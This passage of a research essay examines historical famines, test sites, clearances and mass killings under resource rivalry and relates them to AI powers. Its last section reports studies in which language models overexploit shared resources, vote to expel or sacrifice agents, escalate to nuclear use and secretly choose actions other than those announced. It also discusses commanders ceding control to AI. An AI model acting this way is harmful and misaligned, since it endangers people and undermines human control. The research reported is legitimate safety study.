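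Stalin's deadline proved accurate. Germany invaded in June 1941, and Soviet factories then built far more tanks than German factories did. Soviet citizens gained something from this industry, because a German victory would have been catastrophic for them. But the famine contributed little to it. Davies and Wheatcroft describe investment plans so unrealistic that they wasted resources on projects the state had to abandon. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that the country could have industrialised almost as fast without forcing peasants onto collective farms.

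### Overtaking Britain in steel

In November 1957 Mao Zedong announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in steel within 15 years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had just said that his country would overtake the United States. Mao soon shortened the deadline to a few years, and the Great Leap Forward began in 1958. The government merged farms into huge communes and put tens of millions of peasants to work making steel in small furnaces, often by melting down pots and tools. Much of the metal was useless, and crops rotted because too few people were left to harvest them.

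In *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward*, An, Li and Yang blame the campaign's timetable for the fall in China's grain output. To meet it, planners moved labour and other resources from farming to industry and took so much grain that peasants were too hungry to work well, which made the next harvest smaller. By official figures, grain output fell by more than a quarter between 1958 and 1960.

Estimates of the deaths in China's Great Famine range from 16.5 million to 45 million. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that the countryside as a whole kept enough food to avoid a famine that severe, so some places must have had far less than others. They also found that more people died in regions that grew more food per person. They attribute this to how planners set food quotas. Planners took a larger share from more productive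 regions, based the quotas on expected harvests, and did not adjust them when the harvest was worse.

In a hypothetical example, two regions have the same population, and each needs 55 units of grain to survive. Planners intend to leave each region 80 units, but both harvests come in 15% below expectations.

| | Poorer region | Richer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 100 | 200 |
| Quota | 20 | 120 |
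| Actual harvest | 85 | 170 |
| Left to eat | 65 | 50 |

The richer region starves even though the regions have an average of 57.5 units of grain left, which is enough. This is because the same percentage shortfall means losing twice as many units there, while its quota stays the same.

Better information might have prevented this, but local leaders exaggerated harvests to please their superiors. When peasants said they had no grain, officials often assumed they were hiding it.

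The security case for the Great Leap was weaker than Stalin's. China had dangerous enemies, above all the United States, but Britain, the country it aimed to overtake, was chosen for prestige and had no plans to attack. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao. If the Great Leap had been vital to China's defence, Peng should have been among its keenest supporters. Mao dismissed him and began purging people with similar views. That year the state took about two-fifths of the grain harvest and exported more than 4 million tons. China passed Britain in steel output in the mid-1970s, when British output was already falling.

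### Islands, steppe and mines

Governments in the nuclear race placed a much heavier burden on a few places than on the public as a whole. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study led by Stephen Schwartz, put American spending on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 prices. Taxpayers shared this heavy cost, and they may have benefited if the weapons helped to deter a third world war. People who lived near the tests and mines had the same protection but suffered most of the physical harm.

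In February 1946 the American military governor of the Marshall Islands asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave so that the navy could test atomic bombs there. He told them the tests were for the good of mankind and would help end all wars. They nearly starved on the first island they went to, and most eventually settled on Kili, which has no lagoon to fish in. The United States tested 23 bombs at Bikini by 1958. The largest, in March 1954, dropped fallout on more than 80 people from Rongelap Atoll, many of whom later developed thyroid disease. Some Bikinians went home in the 1970s but had to leave again in 1978 because their food was contaminated.

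The first Bikini tests were partly a contest between the American navy and air force over whether ships could survive a nuclear attack. They were not a response to a Soviet bomb, since the Soviet Union had none until 1949. Later tests had much more to do with the Soviet Union.

In 2001 a tribunal created by the two governments awarded the Bikinians $563 million, but it had so little money that it paid them less than 1% of the award. The United States has also put more than $100 million into trust funds for them.

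The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, between 1949 and 1989. Officials often left nearby villagers in place and told them little or nothing about radiation. Kazakhstan's government says the tests affected about 1.5 million people. That figure covers everyone who lived in the affected area, and most of them received much smaller doses than the villagers nearest the site. Kazakhstan passed a compensation law in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and has paid small sums and provided benefits from its own budget.

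American companies mined nearly 30 million tons of uranium ore on Navajo land between 1944 and 1986, at first entirely for the government's weapons programme. Several thousand Navajo men worked in the mines, where they breathed radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Many of the mines had little ventilation. Gilliland and colleagues reported in 2000 that of 94 Navajo men diagnosed with lung cancer between 1969 and 1993, 63 had been uranium miners. More than 500 abandoned mines remain on Navajo land.

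The US government wanted uranium for the arms race, but that hardly excuses leaving the mines unventilated. Doctors had known since the nineteenth century that miners in similar European mines died of lung disease. The US Public Health Service began studying American uranium miners in 1950 without warning them of the danger. Its specialists recommended ventilation, and fans would have cost very little compared with the weapons. The federal government set no enforceable limit on radon in mines until the late 1960s.

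In 1990 Congress apologised and offered $100,000 to miners who had fallen ill, or to their families, and $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site. By the time the programme lapsed in 2024, it had paid roughly $2.6 billion to about 41,000 people, including test-site workers. Congress revived and extended it in 2025.

### Do weapons crowd out schools and clinics?

Famines and test sites are extreme cases. In an ordinary arms race, the more likely danger is that money for weapons comes out of health and education. Economists have tested for decades whether this happens, with mixed results.

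Lin, Ali and Lu (2015) studied 29 rich countries between 1988 and 2005 and found that governments that spent more on the military also tended to spend more on health and education. Fan, Liu and Coyte (2018) covered 197 countries between 2000 and 2013 and found that higher military spending tended to go with lower health spending, especially in poorer countries. Coutts and colleagues (2019) found no sign that military spending had displaced health spending in Arab countries in the years before the uprisings of 2011.

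The studies disagree partly because they measure spending differently. Fan and colleagues look at shares of the government's budget. When the military's share rises, the combined share of everything else must fall, even if the government spends more on everything. Suppose a government spends 10 on arms, 20 on health and 70 on other things, then raises taxes and spends 20 on arms, 21 on health and the same 70 on other things. Health spending has gone up, but its share has dropped from 20% to about 19%. In rich countries, a growing economy can also raise both military and health spending, which could hide a trade-off.

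Governments that rearm quickly seem to usually look for new money before they cut services. Marzian and Trebesch reviewed past build-ups in *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup?* (2025) and found that governments mostly borrowed and raised taxes. Britain and Germany did so in 1909. But later governments may cut services to repay the debt, so a study that looks only a few years ahead could miss those cuts.

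Carter and Palmer (2015) found that autocracies at war tended to cut social spending, while democracies mostly kept it up. The evidence as a whole gives people in rich democracies little reason to expect an arms race to close their schools, but people in poor countries and autocracies have more reason to worry.

### Rivalry or unchecked rulers?

The people who suffered most in these races had little say in how their government treated them, and that mattered much more than whether the government needed their work.

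| | Did the government need their work? | Could they vote it out? | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workers, 1909 | yes | many men could | dearer tobacco and spirits |
| German workers, 1909 | yes | no, though men elected the parliament | dearer everyday goods |
| Soviet peasants | yes | no | famine |
| Chinese peasants | yes | no | famine |
| Navajo miners | yes | Arizona and New Mexico barred most of them until 1948 | lung cancer |
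| Bikini islanders | no | no | loss of their home |
| Villagers near Semipalatinsk | not for the tests | no | radiation |

Seven groups are too few to prove anything, and the vote was not a complete defence. Most of the people downwind of the Nevada tests were American citizens who could vote, but officials assured them that the fallout was harmless, and voters can do little about a danger that the government conceals. Once people knew more, public alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet tests above ground. At Semipalatinsk, mass protests began in February 1989, when Soviet citizens had only recently become free to organise them, and the last test took place that October. The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations about the tests in 1954, but the United States went on testing there for four more years.

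A democratic government can also treat some of the people it rules badly. In 1943, during the war with Japan, perhaps 3 million people died of famine in Bengal, which Britain ruled. British ministers, whom Bengalis could not vote out as British voters could, repeatedly refused to divert enough ships to bring in grain.

Governments wanted grain, uranium and test sites because of their rivalry, and they used it as an excuse when people objected. But rivalry does not explain why they kept causing harm that did nothing for their security. Stalin could have asked for food aid without losing any factories. Mao ignored his defence minister, and American officials left uranium mines without ventilation fans. In each case, the people affected had no way to punish those who made the decision. Rivalry and unchecked rule can also reinforce each other, because a leader who seems to be saving the country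 from its enemies can silence critics more easily.

The famines are hard to reconcile with the idea that rulers look after people whose work they need. Farming made up around half of the Soviet economy in 1928 and about four-fifths of China's in 1959, according to Markevich and colleagues, and peasants did nearly all of it. Soviet planners set their original quotas to leave peasants enough food to work well. In China, the famine struck the rural areas where the Communist Party had its strongest support, including the home provinces of some of its leaders.

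The peasants' labour did not save them, partly because each state needed a harvest but did not need any particular peasant to bring it in. Peasants also could not bargain, because they could not legally strike, sell their grain elsewhere or move away. When they worked less, their rulers treated it as sabotage and took more. The Soviet government partly replaced the dead with tractors, sending extra ones to the regions with the most Ukrainians. Grain output there recovered by 1936, but the rural population had not recovered by 1939.

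The need for labour eventually had some effect. Soviet death rates returned to normal in 1934 after the state eased its demands, and in 1961 China cut its quotas and began importing millions of tons of grain, but by then millions of people had died. Work might protect people just as poorly in an age of advanced AI if they still had jobs but had lost their votes and their freedom to strike or leave.

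## When have rulers cleared or killed people to gain resources?

Stalin and Mao wanted grain and let millions of the people who grew it die. Other rulers have decided they would be better off without a whole group of people. By 2010 the Political Instability Task Force, an American research project, had counted 50 mass killings since the Second World War, which killed between 12 and 25 million civilians. Hatred played a part in many of them, but some economists have asked whether a ruler who hated nobody could still gain from mass killing.

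### Fewer people to share with

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, model a country with two groups, one of which controls the government. The groups decide whether to go to war and how hard to fight. These choices determine each group's chance of ending up in power. Whichever group ends up in power then divides the country's income, which comes partly from people's work and partly from natural resources such as oil. It can favour itself, but must give the other group a minimum share that depends on that group's size. Before dividing the income, it can kill members of the other group or drive them out. The model treats killing and expulsion alike because both make the group smaller.

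Killing people can leave rulers with a larger share of a country's income, because fewer people are left to claim one, but it also reduces that income, because the dead no longer produce anything. Income from oil stays the same however many people die, so killing is more likely to enrich rulers in a country that earns a lot from resources and little from work.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a group of 60 people rules a group of 40 and considers killing 20 of the 40.

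| Output per person | Resource income | What each member of the other group must get | Rulers' income if they kill nobody | Rulers' income if they kill 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | half an equal share | 160 | 157.5 |
| 1 | 300 | half an equal share | 320 | 332.5 |
| 3 | 300 | half an equal share | 480 | 472.5 |
| 1 | 300 | nothing | 400 | 380 |
| 1 | 300 | a full equal share | 240 | 285 |

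When resource income is 300, output per person is 1 and the rulers owe each member of the other group half an equal share, killing reduces the country's output by 20 units. But the rulers' payment to the other group falls from 80 to 47.5, so they gain 12.5 units overall. If each person produced 3 units, the lost output would exceed the saving.

As the last two rows illustrate, rulers who owe the other group nothing lose by killing, because they already keep everything its members produce, while rulers who must share equally have the most to gain from it. Esteban and colleagues warn that forcing a bad government to treat a minority better could therefore fuel massacres. They see democratisation as one source of this danger, and cite the sociologist Michael Mann's conclusion that newly democratising governments are more likely to commit murderous ethnic cleansing than stable authoritarian ones.

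The result requires a government that must share with a group but can kill its members without being punished. Courts strong enough to enforce equal shares can usually punish killers too, so the danger is greatest when outsiders pressure a government with weak courts to promise fair treatment. The danger also depends on the payment rising with the number of people. If the rulers owed the group a fixed total, to be divided among the survivors, killing would save the rulers nothing.

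A smaller ruling group gains less from killing. If 40 people ruled 60, with resource income of 300 and half an equal share owed, killing 20 of the 60 would gain the rulers only 5 units instead of 12.5. In a country with one large group and one small one, the model predicts that only the large group may be willing to kill after a victory. The small group knows this and fights harder to avoid losing. When the groups are about equal in size, either both are willing to kill or neither is. If both are, fear of a massacre makes both fight harder.

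### How well the model fits

In the final version of the paper, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) tested the predictions by comparing countries and by comparing ethnic groups. Both comparisons supported them, and oil, gas and diamonds increased the risk of mass killing. Earlier research also supports them. It found that mass killings have been less common in richer countries and in those more open to trade, and more common in countries with a few large ethnic groups than in those with many small ones.

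These are correlations, and some of the effect of resources may come through civil war. Oil and diamonds can pay for rebellions, and mass killings are more likely during civil wars, especially when the government faces strong guerrillas with popular support. A government fighting such guerrillas may kill civilians to cut off their food and recruits, regardless of what it expects to earn from oil.

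These motives are hard to separate in Darfur, in western Sudan. From 2003, government-backed Arab militias killed between 70,000 and 400,000 people there, mostly black Africans, and drove about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people from their homes. Esteban and colleagues point out that Sudan's oil income was growing, its workers were not very productive, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections, all of which fits their model. But rebels in Darfur had also just taken up arms, and herders and farmers there had been fighting over land and water for years.

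Most studies find that autocracies commit more mass killings, but democracy may protect people less than this suggests. Esteban and colleagues found no clear effect of autocracy once they accounted for the tendency of killings to continue from one year to the next and for some other differences between countries. Elections could still reduce killings, because the way autocrats govern may make their countries poorer or more divided.

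### Why people at home have been in more danger than foreigners

Mass killings took place in 50 of the 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, about a third, and in none of the 23 wars between states. Esteban and colleagues argue that the winners of a civil war can gain income by killing the losers, because they otherwise have to go on sharing the country with them. In their account, a state that defeats a foreign army owes the foreign population nothing, so it gains no income by killing them.

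These figures count against the idea that rivalry between AI powers would lead directly to mass killing. A government can beat a rival without killing its people, and on these figures, Chinese and American civilians would have less to fear from each other's governments than from their own. Rivalry could still harm people indirectly, because a government in an expensive race has more use for income it would otherwise share at home. In the worked contest, a more valuable prize left people with less energy.

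However, 23 wars are a small sample, and states hardly ever annexed their neighbours in those decades. The Korean War of 1950–53, which began as a fight between two Korean governments, involved mass killing, and the Second World War involved it on an enormous scale. Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, reports an estimate that 43 to 54 million noncombatants died because of war in the twentieth century, but warns that nobody knows civilian losses even to the nearest million.

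Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examined wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that governments target civilians mainly out of desperation or because they want to annex land. Governments become desperate when a war of attrition drags on, and attacking civilians then seems like a way to save their soldiers' lives and force the enemy to give up. Britain's naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, for example, kept out food as well as weapons. Estimates of the German civilians who died of hunger and related disease range from about 400,000 to more than 700,000.

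Governments that want land have a different reason to attack the people living on it. Those people may help the enemy's army during the war and rebel after it. Cochran and Downes (2010) distinguish attacks on civilians meant to make a government surrender from attacks meant to remove a group from a territory. An attacker that wants the land has a reason to continue until the people have gone, even after the government surrenders.

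Desperation affects democracies too. *Restraint or Propellant* (Downes 2007) found that democracies killed about as many civilians in wars of attrition as autocracies did, and perhaps more. It found no sign that democracies had become gentler in recent wars. According to *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians* (Kinsella 2008), Downes did not find that racial or cultural differences were an independent cause of these killings. As a war gets worse, governments and soldiers increasingly describe the enemy as barbarians, which helps them justify what they are already doing.

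In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald (2023) studied 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003 and found that three-quarters of the states fighting them targeted civilians, compared with less than a third of states in wars with one another. Mass killing was nearly twice as common in the colonial wars. Colonial armies were more likely to target civilians when they saw their opponents as a different race, when those opponents fought as guerrillas, and when the colonial government relied on settlers or local allies to keep control. MacDonald cites an estimate that wars of colonial expansion killed 25 to 30 million people, nearly all of them civilians.

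The disagreement about race may be smaller than it looks. In most wars between states, recognised governments fought each other, and even bitter enemies accepted that some rules applied. Colonial officials often denied that the people they fought had a state, and used race to explain why the rules did not cover them.

### Colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted labour

European colonists treated people differently depending on whether they wanted their land or their work. In *The Settler Complex*, Wolfe (2013) compares Native Americans with enslaved Africans in the American South. Enslaved people were valuable property, and owners kept them alive, though they did not treat them kindly. Their numbers kept growing after the United States banned the import of slaves in 1808. Native Americans occupied land that settlers wanted, so the settlers and their governments tried to get rid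 of them.

In the 1830s the US government forced about 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws out of the South-East, and planters brought hundreds of thousands of enslaved people to grow cotton there. The Cherokees had a written constitution and in 1832 won a Supreme Court case against the state of Georgia, where prospectors had recently found gold. The government still removed them, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died in the camps or on the journey west.

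Settlers usually began by trying to make local people work for them. According to Wolfe, they soon gave up in most industries, because local people could escape to relatives nearby and many died of European diseases. It was also unwise for settlers to depend on people they hoped to replace. They brought in slaves, convicts or indentured workers, and called the local people lazy. Wolfe notes that settlers could see the same people as good workers once they had been shipped elsewhere. For example, Queensland's sugar planters imported Fijians to avoid relying on Aboriginal people, while colonists in Fiji imported South Asians to avoid relying on Fijians.

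Settler colonies are therefore a closer match for an AI power than most oil states are. Like settlers who brought their own workers, a company that brought its own robots would not need the inhabitants and might well want their land.

**The Highland Clearances.** Between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tens of thousands of tenants, often to make room for sheep farmers, who could pay much more rent than families who grew oats and kept a few cattle. Between 1807 and 1821, the Sutherland estate's agents moved between 6,000 and 10,000 people from the inland valleys to small coastal plots, sometimes burning houses so that nobody could return. A court tried one agent, Patrick Sellar, over deaths during the 1814 evictions and acquitted him.

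Many landlords wanted to keep the people they evicted. War with France had cut off Spanish supplies of an alkali used to make soap and glass, and landlords on the west coast and islands could get a substitute by paying tenants to burn seaweed. They lobbied for a law in 1803 that made emigration more expensive. After the war, the price of seaweed ash collapsed, and landlords complained that they had too many tenants. When blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846, far fewer people died than in Ireland, partly because of charity and help from some landlords. But over the next decade, landlords and a charitable society paid for about 16,000 people to emigrate, and some estates gave their tenants little choice.

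The same families thus went from an asset to a burden within a generation, as premise 4 predicts. The landlords mostly moved them, since they could get the land without killing anyone and there was somewhere to send them. In 1886, Parliament gave the remaining small tenants secure tenure, which largely ended the landlords' power to evict them. By then, many of these tenants had the vote, and they had been withholding rent and occupying land.

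**The Congo Free State.** King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. Demand for rubber soared in the 1890s as bicycles and then cars came into use, and the Congo's forests were full of wild rubber vines. Leopold needed Africans to collect the rubber. His officials and the companies he licensed set quotas for each village, held women hostage until the men delivered, and burned villages that resisted. Soldiers cut off victims' hands to prove they had not wasted bullets.

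Nobody took a census beforehand, and estimates of the population loss range from about 1 million to 10 million or more. Killing caused part of the loss, but hunger, exhaustion, disease and a falling birth rate probably caused more, because people forced into the forest for weeks could not tend their crops.

The need for labour did so little to protect the Congolese partly because their rulers wanted to collect rubber quickly. Planters in Asia were already growing rubber trees, which would undercut wild rubber once they matured. A company that expected only a few profitable years had little reason to care whether its workers would be alive in ten years. It also lost very little when a worker died because, unlike a slave owner in Virginia, it had not bought its workers and could not sell them.

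These deaths do not fit the model in *Strategic Mass Killings*, in which rulers kill to reduce the population. Leopold would have wanted more people, because their labour was very valuable to him, and he used violence to get it cheaply. The Congolese had no vote in Belgium, and the Belgian government took the colony away from him only under pressure from a campaign by foreign missionaries, journalists and diplomats.

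### The Hunger Plan

In 1941 the German government planned to starve tens of millions of people so that it could feed its army and keep fighting. This is the closest historical case to the argument about AI powers.

The plan grew out of the British blockade of the First World War. Nazi leaders believed that hunger at home had caused Germany's collapse in 1918 and were determined not to let it happen again. According to a League of Nations official who spoke with him in August 1939, Hitler said he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out. Germany then conquered much of Europe, which made its food problem worse. Britain blockaded the whole area, and several of the conquered countries had relied on imported grain and animal feed.

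Herbert Backe, the senior official in Germany's food ministry, thought Germany could get the food it needed from the Soviet Union. Russia had exported a lot of grain before 1914, and Backe reasoned that the surplus had disappeared because the population had grown by about 30 million, mostly in the towns. He expected the surplus to return if Germany cut off the towns and the northern forests from the farmland of the south. At a meeting on 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion, senior officials agreed that the whole German army would have to live on Soviet food by the third year of the war. According to the minutes, they accepted that many millions of people would starve as a result.

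Guidelines issued three weeks later described tens of millions of people in the northern regions as "superfluous" and stated that they would die or move to Siberia. The guidelines ruled out saving them with food from the south, on the grounds that this would reduce Europe's food supply and weaken Germany's ability to hold out in the war with Britain.

The army couldn't carry out the plan in full because it did not have enough men to seal off whole cities and regions, and people walked into the countryside to barter for food. The policy was deadliest for people the Germans had trapped. About 3 million of the roughly 5.7 million Soviet soldiers they captured died from hunger, cold, disease and shooting, some 2 million of them by February 1942. At least 800,000 civilians died in Leningrad, which German and Finnish forces besieged for nearly 900 days.

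Within months, the planners proved wrong about how many people Germany could do without. The war did not end in 1941 as they had expected, and German factories ran short of workers. In late October Hitler approved the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners as labour, but most of those still alive were too weak to work. Germany then forced nearly 3 million Soviet civilians to work in the Reich. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told his officers that the prisoners' deaths were regrettable because Germany had lost their labour.

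The need for labour did restrain the killing, but only late and only for some people. It protected Jews much less. In 1942 the SS murdered Jewish workers in occupied Poland whom the army wanted to keep in its workshops. A new food shortage that summer gave officials another reason for killings they already intended.

Germany's 1941 plan to starve cities came from its rulers' ideology as well as fear of hunger. Germany had also faced a blockade in 1918, when it occupied Ukraine to get grain. It signed a treaty with the Ukrainian government, replaced that government when deliveries fell short, and took grain from peasants by force. It got far less than the million tons it had been promised, yet it made no plan to starve the cities. By 1941, Germany's rulers regarded Slavs as inferior and wanted to settle Germans on their land. Because of military rivalry, they also had a deadline and an argument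 for the plan that practical officials in the food ministry could accept.

### Who would the victims be?

In nearly all of these cases, the rulers had marked the victims as outsiders before the violence began. The Highlanders are a partial exception, since many of their landlords were the heirs of their own clan chiefs, and rulers also treated them the least violently. A division between the owners of AI and everyone else would be different, because the owners would have relatives, employees and fellow citizens on the other side, and they have no tradition of regarding most of humanity as another race.

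However, rulers can also label members of their own group as outsiders. Many of the 1.5 to 2 million people who died under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia between 1975 and 1979 belonged to the same ethnic group as the leadership. The regime called people it had driven out of the cities "new people" and told them, "To keep you is no gain, to lose you is no loss." Those same people were growing the regime's rice, so the slogan had more to do with contempt than economics. An AI power might find it easier to apply such a label to an existing minority, migrants or the inhabitants of conquered land than to its whole population.

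Suppose that, in the model from *Strategic Mass Killings*, the ruling group makes up one person in 100 and must share income in proportion to numbers. If it killed half of everyone else, the others would still be 98% of the population, down from 99%, and it would owe them almost the same share of income. To reduce their share to half, it would have to kill 98 of the other 99. A tiny elite would therefore gain almost nothing from a massacre as large as any in history, and would run an enormous risk of revolt.

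If the rulers instead owed each person a fixed sum, such as the cost of staying alive, every death would save them money. The saving would be very small in a rich economy where necessities stayed cheap. It would be larger if people lived on scarce land, but the rulers would gain as much by driving them off it as by killing them.

The findings about low productivity also may not apply to people whose work has no value at all. In the countries where mass killings took place, a farmer might produce little, but farmers together still fed the towns and the army. In the model, rulers who had to share anything with people who produced nothing would gain by killing them, unless the killing itself caused losses. No country has ever been in that position. A country with advanced AI would also be very rich, and rich countries have had fewer mass killings. But those countries grew rich through their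 people's work, so their record may offer little reassurance.

Migrant workers in the Gulf monarchies are easy to replace, but they have no claim to share in resource income, so the rulers would gain nothing by killing them. In the model, people are in most danger when their claim is large enough that rulers would gain by avoiding it, but too weak to protect them.

Many Soviet civilians survived the Hunger Plan because Germany had too few soldiers to guard every road and stop every trade. Cheap drones and cameras could do that work. Using machines to kill would also avoid the strain that shooting people put on some of the SS squads, which was one reason the Nazis turned to gas.

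Rulers have usually found it easier to remove people than to kill them, as long as the people had somewhere to go. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands could send their tenants to Canada because Canada wanted settlers, and those settlers took land from the people already living there. If every power had machines to do its work, none would need the people that another drove out.

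## How do AI systems behave in contests over resources?

The rulers behind past clearances and famines made the decisions themselves and relied on other people to carry them out. An AI power might leave much of the deciding and the carrying out to AI systems. The outcome would then depend on how those systems behave when resources are short, as well as on what their owner wants.

### Why rivals might let AI decide

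A government may give up human control so that it can act faster. If an attack unfolds faster than officials can meet, a government that waits for them may lose. Human checks also take many people when an army has many weapons. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones that each find a possible target once an hour, and an officer needs three minutes to check each target. The army then needs 50 officers checking constantly, while an enemy that skips the checks needs none. Each government may also give up human control simply because it expects the other to.

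Military commanders can hand control to an AI without deciding to. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that commanders who keep the final say may come to approve an AI's advice with little thought, which in practice leaves the AI in charge. The paper notes that by July 2023 the US Defense Department was reportedly testing five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for military planning.

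Automating the work of soldiers, police and planners would remove people who might refuse or question an order. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. An AI planner could also hold back if its developers had trained it to. Researchers have mostly used games to study how much restraint models show.

### Sharing a fishery

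*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every copy privately decides how much to catch. The copies then see one another's catches and talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each copy catches 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, but if each catches 15, the remaining 25 grow back only to 50. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, but the copies graze sheep on a shared pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

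The models of 2024 did badly. GPT-4o, the best of the 15, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most models never kept it going that long, and several ruined it in the first month.

The main problem seems to have been a lack of foresight. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the better models from talking to one another, overuse rose by 22%. They also reminded each copy that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a certain amount, a version of the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Communities then lasted four months longer on average. But the reminder included the safe amount, so some of the improvement may have come from the models not having to calculate it.

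Cooperation was also fragile. When a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined four cooperative copies of GPT-4o, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an AI system which respects a shared resource will quickly lose out to others that don't, and concludes that all of them need enforceable rules.

Some newer models share well as equals but badly when one has more power. In an experiment in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model draw on a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original amount. Each copy earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool. A copy that takes another $3 therefore gains 25 cents overall ($1 minus 75 cents), but this costs each of the other three 75 cents and leaves less to grow back. The table shows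 the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | All players equal | One player moves last | One player moves last and may take everything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

With only five runs for each entry, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the five other models that Borah tested also did worse on average when power was unequal. GPT-4o mini's pools collapsed within a round or two when one player could take everything, even though the model chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test, so ignorance does not explain the result. The design comes from an experiment with human volunteers, in which giving one player this power also undermined cooperation, so the result is more a warning about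 unequal power than about AI.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) applies the problem to electricity. Four AI systems share a reserve. Each has spare solar power by day and a shortage at night, and each is instructed to keep its own supply going. They overuse the reserve and so fail to keep their supplies going.

More reasoning does not reliably make models more cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o contributed less to a common fund as it took more reasoning steps, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models designed to reason at length more often left others to contribute than traditional models did. Careful thought may favour selfishness in such games because a player can gain by contributing nothing, though in a fishery it may also show that taking too many fish will ruin everyone.

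### When there is not enough for everyone

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the fear that AI systems will treat people as obstacles. It puts eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each of a model's five copies needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. The copies can propose and vote on laws, which are written as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, share out savings or expel a member.

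When fish were plentiful, 75% of communities that could make laws lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those that couldn't, though the difference could be due to chance. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four members. No community without the power to make laws avoided starvation, and only one of the 40 with it did.

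The copies often proposed expelling members, but across all versions they passed only 1.6% of the expulsion laws whose preview named a victim. Their reluctance was not a firm moral objection. In a separate test, the same law won 8% of votes when the preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion when explaining their votes, so they had not missed it.

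Small changes in wording had even larger effects. Under severe scarcity, copies voted for their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest. Support for expelling someone else fell by 28 percentage points when voters read that expulsion required a proper procedure, but by only 10 points when they read that the victim would die. An owner who writes an AI's instructions could probably word them to override most of the moral restraint in models like these.

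Letting the models reason for longer and giving the community a starting reserve of 100 units each raised the number of successful communities from one to 11 out of 40. The increase from longer reasoning came entirely through expulsions, but ten of the 11 communities that succeeded with a reserve kept all five members, because the copies could share out the reserve instead. This supports the hope that a rich AI power would find it easier to keep people alive than to get rid of them. But the members at risk were other copies of the same model, and a model might treat human lives differently.

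### Simulated wars

In the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In another study that year, models were significantly more aggressive than American national security experts in a simulated crisis with China.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models a longer test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% at least one went as far as threatening the other's cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident built into the simulation escalated a less extreme action by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight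 options for conceding or surrendering.

In one scenario, two sides race for the last accessible rare earth deposits, and the side holding more territory after 15 turns gets them all. During one of these games, Gemini threatened to launch nuclear weapons at the other side's population centres.

The rules gave the models good reason to escalate. Each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions also warned leaders that weakness would bring disaster. The scoring counted territory and military losses but not civilian deaths. A model trying only to win could therefore behave much more aggressively than it would with real weapons.

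Differences between games under these rules are more informative. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, a model that passes a safety test in one setting could behave very differently in another. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 also lost every game against another model, so a government that judged models by such results would choose a less restrained one.

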